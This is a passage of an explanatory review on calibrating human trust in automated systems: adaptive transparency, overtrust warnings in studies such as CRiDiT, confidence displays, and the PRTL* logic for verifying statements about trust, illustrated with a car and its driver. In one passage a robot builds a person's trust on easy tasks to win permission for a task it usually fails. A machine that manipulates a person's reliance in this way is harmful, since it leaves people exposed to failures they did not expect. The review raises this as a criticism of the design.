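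Workload matters because people need time to use extra information. In an invented example, an aid is wrong one time in ten, a mistake is as bad as losing 200 seconds, and a person who trusts the aid would otherwise accept everything it recommends. Looking at the aid's sensor images takes her six seconds. If she catches half the errors by looking, the images save ten seconds on average, for a net gain of four. If she is overloaded and catches only a fifth, they save four seconds and are not worth showing, because she spends six looking at them.

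Akash and colleagues compared three control policies with a non-adaptive aid in tests with people, and found that adjusting transparency could improve the team's performance. This approach is easier to defend than making a machine fail deliberately, because everything the person sees is true. But a slow response may come from distrust, a heavy workload or a distraction, and an aid that misidentifies the cause may withhold the image that would have shown the person that the aid was wrong.

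### Warnings against overtrust

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), Okamura and Yamada tested a system that waited for signs of overtrust before intervening. In their online experiment, 116 people used a simulated drone to look for potholes. They could leave the inspection to the drone, which became less reliable in some weather, or do it themselves. If someone kept relying on the drone when they would have done better themselves, the system gave a simple cue to reconsider. The cues significantly improved trust calibration when people were overtrusting the drone.

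Attention warnings in cars respond to a driver who looks away or lets go of the wheel. Okamura and Yamada's cues respond when a person keeps relying on a machine after its performance has dropped, which is closer to the definition of overreliance. The system doesn't have to identify why the person is relying on the machine, because someone who keeps using the drone out of laziness needs the same cue as someone who believes it can see through rain. But the system does need information about how well the drone works in each kind of weather, which the experimenters were able to build into a simulation.

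In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) try something similar for a chatbot, where capability is much harder to establish. CRiDiT scores the person's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness from 0 to 1 and subtracts the second score from the first. A difference above a threshold counts as overtrust, and the chatbot's interface shows a message to verify the output carefully. A difference below the negative of that threshold counts as undertrust, and the message says that the system generally performs well and the user can rely on it. The thresholds were 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.

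Fifteen people used CRiDiT for a total of 144 steps. The human score came mainly from whether they accepted each answer, and partly from their ratings. The trustworthiness score came from a hidden researcher rather than an automatic check of the answers. The researcher recorded good or bad events, such as a fault they had planted, and judged how serious each one was.

CRiDiT classified participants as undertrusting at the start of every session, before the chatbot had answered anything. The starting trustworthiness score was 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge benchmark, while participants' initial trust averaged 0.658. That benchmark is a weak measure of performance on legal or financial tasks, so participants' lower trust may have been reasonable for those tasks, yet CRiDiT's message for undertrust encourages people to rely on the system more.

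Timing also caused some of the overtrust readings. In one session, a planted fault led CRiDiT to lower the chatbot's trustworthiness score from 0.730 to 0.492 before the participant saw the faulty answer. The participant's trust was still 0.876, a gap of 0.384, and it fell to 0.650 once they had rated the answer.

The gap was outside the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps, so the system signaled that action was needed on most steps. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold because the researchers considered them the riskiest, but they exceeded it least often because their gaps were smaller. Beltrão and colleagues give a related warning that questionnaire scores from different settings are hard to compare because people's trust depends on the context.

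Warnings alone seemed to do little, leaving trust unchanged on 21 of 26 overtrust steps. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of overtrust, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because a correction automatically raised the chatbot's score. The person's trust rose in three of those six cases. Extra explanations narrowed the gap in only one of four cases and raised trust in three, although trust was already too high by CRiDiT's measure.

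Ding and colleagues report what 15 people did while using CRiDiT, and they mainly found faults in the design. They do not claim that CRiDiT changed anyone's trust. The study had no comparison group, and the researcher chose when to intervene, often soon after trust had fallen.

### Uncertainty, stated limits and explanations

A machine that shows how confident it is gives people a reason to rely on it more in some cases than in others. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that a confidence score helped people calibrate their trust in a program's predictions but did not make their final decisions more accurate. Knowing that a program may be wrong improves a decision only if the person has a better way to find the answer.

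The display can also do harm if the confidence it shows is false, because people will rely most on the wrong answers with high scores. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, say that developers should check a robot's confidence estimates against how often it is right. In one of their proposed tests, a robot predicts a lower limit for its safety margin, such as how far its contact force stays below a harmful level. If the robot claims 95% confidence in that limit, the true margin should fall below the limit in no more than 5% of trials.

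Stating limits in advance does not require the machine to assess itself continuously. But it may not be enough, since some drivers in the AAA Foundation's study still expected the car to respond to certain hazards even though their training material had ruled this out. A warning before the trip also cannot alert a driver when the car reaches one of its limits.

Explanations have the clearest record of raising people's reliance on wrong output. In the law school test experiment that Guo, Wu and colleagues later reanalysed, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the program's answer whether it was right or wrong. The extra reliance did little harm there, but it would do much more with a program that was usually wrong. In CRiDiT, too, explanations that added detail without correcting anything were followed by higher trust in seven of ten cases.

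Even telling people that a machine is uncertain may increase their trust in it. In both cases where the hidden researcher had CRiDiT's chatbot state its limits, the participant's trust went up. Two cases are very weak evidence, but designers should test whether a disclaimer makes people more careful or just makes the machine seem honest.

### Machines that misjudge their own capability

All of these methods need an estimate of what the machine can do. Chen and colleagues assume that the robot's estimate of how often it will drop the glass is correct and that this rate never changes. If the estimate is wrong, the strategy that did best in their experiments becomes dangerous, because it can create the overtrust it was supposed to prevent. Suppose the robot is programmed as if it could lift the glass but actually drops it 90% of the time. A doubtful person lets it try in 5% of cases, and the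 average loss is about 0.4 points. If the robot first builds her trust by moving the bottles, so that she expects it to succeed 90% of the time, she lets it try in 86% of cases and the average loss rises to 6.7 points.

Something similar can happen on the road. In the FSD crashes in poor visibility, the software detected the problem late or not at all, so a trust model would have compared the driver's trust with a capability the car no longer had.

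Benk and Sokol add that a machine can change the standard by which people judge it. Calibrating trust requires a stable standard, but advice can alter a person's goals and preferences. A hiker who asks for a safe route may start to care mostly about distance after seeing a tool that ranks paths by length. Her trust in the tool would then look better calibrated, even though the tool was no better at finding safe routes.

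The objection is less serious when someone other than the machine can measure its failures. A manufacturer can test a robot on a thousand glasses and give it the failure rate, or find out in which weather a drone misses potholes. The robot can use that rate without understanding its own weaknesses, but the rate has to be for the task at hand. Without a failure rate for glasses, Chen's robot should not use the bottles to gain a person's permission to lift the glass.

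## A logic for verifying statements about trust

Chen's table-clearing robot estimates a person's trust so that it can choose its next action. A car's designer may instead want to know, before anyone drives the car, whether a driver's trust could stay high in conditions the car cannot handle. Simulating a thousand trips might reveal such a case, but finding none would not prove that none exists. A proof needs a precise statement about trust and a way to check it against every trip the designer's model allows. In *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) developed PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic), a logic for writing such statements, and worked out when a computer can check them.

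### Ability and willingness

The logic builds on a theory by the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. In their account, A trusts B with a task when A has a goal and believes that B is able to achieve it (competence trust) and willing to do so (disposition trust). Whether A then relies on B also depends on whether A needs B to reach the goal (strong dependence) or would at least do better with B than without (weak dependence). For example, a passenger may believe that a taxi driver can reach the airport in half an hour but doubt that he will hurry, and still depend on him because there is no train.

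A car has no will, but its hardware may be capable of something its software will not do. The Fords in the BlueCruise crashes had brakes that could stop them for a stationary vehicle, but their cruise control would not apply the brakes for one at the speed the cars were traveling. A driver who expected the car to slow would have been wrong about the software, even though the brakes were capable of it.

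### A game with hidden goals

Model checking automatically proves or disproves that a mathematical model satisfies a statement, by accounting for everything the model could do. Engineers already use programs such as PRISM and Storm to check systems in which some events are random, for example to find out whether a robot has at least a 99% chance of finishing its task. Huang and colleagues wanted to check statements about people's beliefs and trust as well.

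The logic is based on a stochastic multiplayer game, which is a set of states and rules for moving between them. In each state, every player chooses an action, and the combination of actions determines the probability of each possible next state. The players can be people, robots or other machines.

Huang and colleagues then give each player goals, which are lasting attitudes such as a taste for risk, and one intention at a time, which is a plan that determines how the player acts. Players cannot see each other's goals or intentions. Each player starts with a probability, based on experience or social norms, for every goal or intention another player might have, and updates these probabilities after seeing what the other player does.

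Their running example is a game from the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the $15 into $40 and then either shares it equally or keeps it all. If she withholds her money, nothing changes. If Bob cared only about money, he would keep the $40, and if Alice expected this, she would withhold. In experiments, however, most people are willing to invest, according to *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017), a shorter version of the work.

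Kuipers's solution was to count Alice's trust as part of Bob's payoff. If Bob gains the equivalent of $5 by earning her trust and loses the equivalent of $20 by betraying it, sharing the money is worth $25 to him and keeping it is worth $20. Huang and colleagues instead represent what the players believe about each other. Alice is either "active" and invests 90% of the time, or "passive" and invests 30% of the time. Bob is either an "opportunist", who always keeps the money, or an "investor", who wants a long relationship and shares if he is more than 70% sure that Alice is active.

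Bob initially puts the probability that Alice is active at 2/3, which is just too low for him to share. Then she invests, which an active Alice is three times as likely to do as a passive one. The probability rises to

(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7,

or about 86%. If Bob is an investor, he will now share.

### Three operators

PRTL* has operators for belief (B), competence trust (CT) and disposition trust (DT). In the table, ○ means "at the next step" and ◇ means "at some point". The notation is slightly simplified.

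| Formula | In plain English |
|---|---|
| B(Bob, ≥ 0.6) ○(Alice invests) | Bob believes, with a probability of at least 60%, that Alice will invest at the next step |
| CT(Alice, Bob, ≥ 1) ○(Bob shares) | Alice is certain that Bob is able to share at the next step |
| DT(Alice, Bob, ≥ 0.9) ◇(Bob keeps) | Alice trusts Bob, with a probability of at least 90%, to keep the money at some point |

The last formula sounds odd because Alice does not want Bob to keep the money. The operators measure how strongly one player expects something of another, whether or not she wants it, but in Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, trust always serves a goal of the person who trusts. A designer who wants to study trust in their sense has to choose tasks whose failure would leave the person worse off.

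To check whether trust is at least a given value, Huang and colleagues consider every history that Alice thinks possible, given what she has seen. For competence trust, they take the highest chance of success in each history over all the intentions that the rules allow Bob to adopt. For disposition trust, they take the lowest chance over the intentions he might really adopt. They then average these chances over the histories, weighted by how probable Alice thinks each history is.

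Suppose Alice has just invested and thinks Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. Bob is allowed to share in either case, so her competence trust is 1. He will share only if he is an investor, so her disposition trust is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

Alice's trust in Bob would change if they played again. Huang and colleagues mention a repeated game but do not calculate the change. In their example, Alice thinks that an investor shares only three-quarters of the time. If Bob shares in the first game, she knows he is an investor, because an opportunist never shares. If his goal stays the same, her disposition trust for the second game rises from ½ to 1. If he keeps the money, the probability that he is an investor, and therefore her trust, falls to (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × 1) = 1/5.

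### Trust that depends on facts the person does not know

Before Bob decides, Alice's disposition trust is ½, but she gives his sharing a probability of only ½ × ¾ = 3/8. Disposition trust is higher because it uses an investor's actual behaviour, and an investor always shares once Alice has invested, which Alice does not know. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it would be more natural to use her own expectations of Bob, which would make her disposition trust 3/8 too. They chose the simpler definition to avoid modelling what each player believes about the other's beliefs.

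This choice matters for overtrust because a formula that partly uses the machine's real behaviour can hide some of the person's mistake. For example, a model of George McGee's trust that used his Tesla's actual braking rules would leave out his false belief that it would brake.

All players in PRTL* also know the true probabilities of physical events, so a designer cannot simply give the driver in a model a false belief about the car's failure rate. The designer could instead include two kinds of car, one reliable and one unreliable, and make the driver too confident of having the reliable kind.

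Huang and Kwiatkowska suggest a formula for detecting overtrust. When an agency has rated Bob's trustworthiness at q based on his investment record, Alice overtrusts him if her disposition trust in his being an investor exceeds q. This matches the definition of overtrust if q is right for the task and conditions. For example, a car's average rating would be a poor choice of q for a drive into low sun.

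The logic also has operators for dependence. In Huang and Kwiatkowska's definition, Alice is strongly dependent on Bob if she trusts him to bring about a result and does not believe it will happen otherwise. She is weakly dependent if relying on him gives a better chance of success than doing nothing. In the 2019 version, weak dependence compares Bob's help with the best Alice could do herself. This is closer to a driver's choice, because the alternative to automated steering is to steer by hand. But the operator compares only probabilities of success, so a designer would have to add the losses from failure to find out whether the driver should rely on the car. Huang and colleagues suggest extending the operator to expected rewards, which could include those losses.

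### What a computer can decide

No program can decide, for every model and every statement in PRTL*, whether the model satisfies the statement. Huang and colleagues prove this by showing that such a program could also solve a problem already proved unsolvable. In that problem, a machine moves between states at random as it reads a string of letters, and one must decide whether some string gives it at least a certain probability of finishing in an accepting state.

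The result holds even for statements about a single agent's beliefs. Agents in the logic remember everything they have observed, so their beliefs can keep taking new values forever, and a program that checks these values one by one may never finish. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for restricted versions of the problem that a program can always solve.

| Restricted version | What a designer can ask about | What she gives up | Computation |
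|---|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | Beliefs and trust over a fixed number of steps | "Always" and "until" | At most exponential time |
| PRTL*₁ | One agent's trust over an unlimited run | Beliefs about trust, the probability that trust reaches a level, and intentions that depend on trust | Memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, though the time may grow exponentially |
| PQRTL*₁ | The probability that an agent eventually becomes certain of a lasting fact | Every degree of trust short of certainty | Polynomial time |

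With BPRTL*, a designer can ask whether a driver will overtrust the car within the next ten steps, but not whether she ever will. This restriction allows the driver's intentions to depend on her trust, so the model can include a driver who picks up her phone once her trust passes 90%.

PRTL*₁ covers unlimited time but leaves out that kind of driver. It also requires the truth of a statement about trust to depend only on which states the person considers possible, not on how probable she thinks each one is. Suppose a driver always considers two kinds of car possible, reliable and unreliable, and 100 uneventful trips raise her trust in the car from 80% to 95%. If each trip returns the model to the same states, PRTL*₁ cannot handle the statement that her trust is below 90%, because it changes from true to false while the states she considers possible stay the same. PRTL*₁ thus excludes the gradual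 growth of trust that may lead drivers to stop watching the road.

PQRTL*₁ takes the least computation to check but has the narrowest use. A designer could use it to ask how likely a driver is to become certain that a camera has failed for good. It could not be used to ask how likely she is to become 99% sure, although that should be more than enough for her to take over. What she becomes certain of must also remain true once it becomes true, which rules out glare that comes and goes.

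Huang and colleagues consider BPRTL* the best basis for a working program. Its limit on the number of steps is a real drawback, but a designer can set the limit high enough to cover the part of a trip she is worried about.

### A car that leaves its operational design domain

Both versions of the paper cite a fatal Autopilot crash as an example of overtrust, but they illustrate the logic with examples about Alice and Bob. The following example of a driver and a car is invented.

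Suppose a car always brakes for a crossing vehicle inside its operational design domain and never does so outside it. The car turns onto a road outside the domain. The driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the car has left the domain, so her trust that it will brake is 95%. The car steers as smoothly as before, and she sees no reason to change her mind.

The designer adds a warning icon. It appears within one step on 90% of the occasions when the car leaves its domain, and falsely on 1% of the occasions when it has not left. She then writes two statements, in which ∀□ means "always, on every possible trip" and P gives a probability:

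- ∀□(car leaves domain → ○ DT(driver, car, ≤ 0.2) brakes)
- ∀□(car leaves domain → P(≥ 0.9) ○ DT(driver, car, ≤ 0.2) brakes)

The first statement is that whenever the car leaves its domain, the driver's trust that it will brake is at most 20% one step later. The second is that whenever the car leaves its domain, there is at least a 90% chance that the driver's trust will be that low one step later.

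If the icon appears, the driver's trust falls to (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.9), or about 17%. That happens 90% of the time, so the second statement is true. The first is false because on the other 10% of trips the driver takes the missing icon as evidence that all is well, and her trust rises to 99.5% even though the car cannot brake for crossing traffic. An unreliable warning can therefore increase overtrust when it fails.

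PRTL*₁ allows the form of the first statement, although the model would also have to meet the condition on states. It does not allow the form of the second, because that statement concerns the probability that trust reaches a given level. To check the second statement with BPRTL*, the designer would have to drop "always" and start the model at the moment the car leaves its domain.

The designer could also write a formula for the car's estimate of the driver's trust. One of Huang and colleagues' formulas describes Bob's belief about how far Alice trusts him. A similar formula, B(car, ≥ 0.7) DT(driver, car, ≥ 0.9) brakes, would be true if the software assigned at least a 70% probability to the driver's trust being 90% or more. If the car could form such an estimate, it could warn her when the formula was true.

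*Cognitive reasoning and trust in human-robot interactions* (2017), an overview of the logic, also raises the question of how much robots should trust people. A designer could require the software to allow hands-free driving only while its trust that the driver is watching the road stays above a set level. The software would have to judge attention more accurately than BlueCruise did when it classified the San Antonio driver as attentive.

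### Other logics of trust

Other researchers had already expressed Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory in modal logic, which adds operators such as "A believes that" to ordinary logic. One example is *A logic of trust and reputation*, which Andreas Herzig, Emiliano Lorini and colleagues published in 2010. Huang and Kwiatkowska say none of this earlier work was quantitative or dealt with automatic verification.

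Their claim about numbers is too broad, because the works they list include Audun Jøsang's *A logic for uncertain probabilities* (2001), which represents opinions numerically. But the contrast is useful for logics that can express only whether A trusts B. A designer could use such a logic to state that a driver trusts her car on the motorway and not in town, but not that the driver's trust is 95% when it should be 60%. Most overtrust is a matter of degree, as in the second case.

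A drawback of using numbers is that a designer who uses PRTL* has to supply a probability for every belief the driver starts with, and she may have little evidence for any of them. A logic without numbers would let her state only what she knows, for example that the driver believes the car can stop for a red light.

### Whether the model matches the person

A proof in PRTL* covers every trip in the model, but it applies to real drivers only if they think and act as the model assumes. In the warning icon example, the second statement is true for a driver who initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the car has left its domain. If she starts at 4%, her trust after seeing the icon is about 21%, and the statement is false. If she starts at 1%, her trust after seeing it is 52%. No survey could measure a driver's expectations precisely enough to tell 4% from 5%.

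A designer can reduce this problem by checking the statement for a range of drivers instead of one. Here it holds for any driver who initially believes there is at least a 4.3% chance that the car has left. The designer could then redesign the icon until the statement held for nearly everyone. If the icon appeared falsely on one occasion in 1,000 instead of one in 100, a driver who initially put the chance at 1% would end with trust of about 10%.

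Testing a range of numbers does not help if the form of the model is wrong. Players in PRTL* remember every observation and update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Some drivers in the AAA Foundation's experiment did not, since they still expected the car to handle certain hazards after their training material had ruled this out. A designer who modeled drivers as perfectly rational would have concluded that the material was good enough.

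Huang and colleagues want to add fading memory to their model, since people tend to remember recent experiences better. This would make the model more realistic, and it could make the general problem decidable if agents discarded old observations completely. Fading memory might also help describe the volunteers in the staged fire, who seem to have given little weight to the robot's earlier detour.

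The designer also has to specify how trust leads to action. Bob shares when his belief passes 70%, and if the threshold were 90%, he would keep the money even after Alice invested. Under a similar rule, a driver might look away once her trust passes some level. That rule would fail for a driver who looks away because she is exhausted, and perhaps for the driver in Mountain View, who already knew about Autopilot's fault at that exit. A proof that trust stays low would not show that such drivers watch the road.

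In 2019 Huang and colleagues had not built a model checker for PRTL*, and none is known to have appeared since. The closest later work is a 2022 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Modelling human-like decision making and social trust using probabilistic programming*. It describes a program that simulates how people with particular goals and emotions will behave, and can also learn their characteristics from data. The simulated people do not have to be fully rational, which removes one of the weaknesses of PRTL*. But simulation only predicts behaviour and does not prove, as a model checker would, that a statement holds in every case the model allows.

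The thesis also tests the model on people playing the trust game against a computer program. The model predicted their behaviour as well as the best existing methods, and sometimes better. This is encouraging for the general approach of modelling goals and beliefs, but it does not validate a model of drivers. A betrayed player finds out at once and can respond in the next round, while a driver may go for months without learning that her car cannot detect a crossing truck. Testing a model of drivers' trust would require asking drivers in a simulator how much they trusted the car before and after a warning, and comparing their answers with the numbers in the proof.
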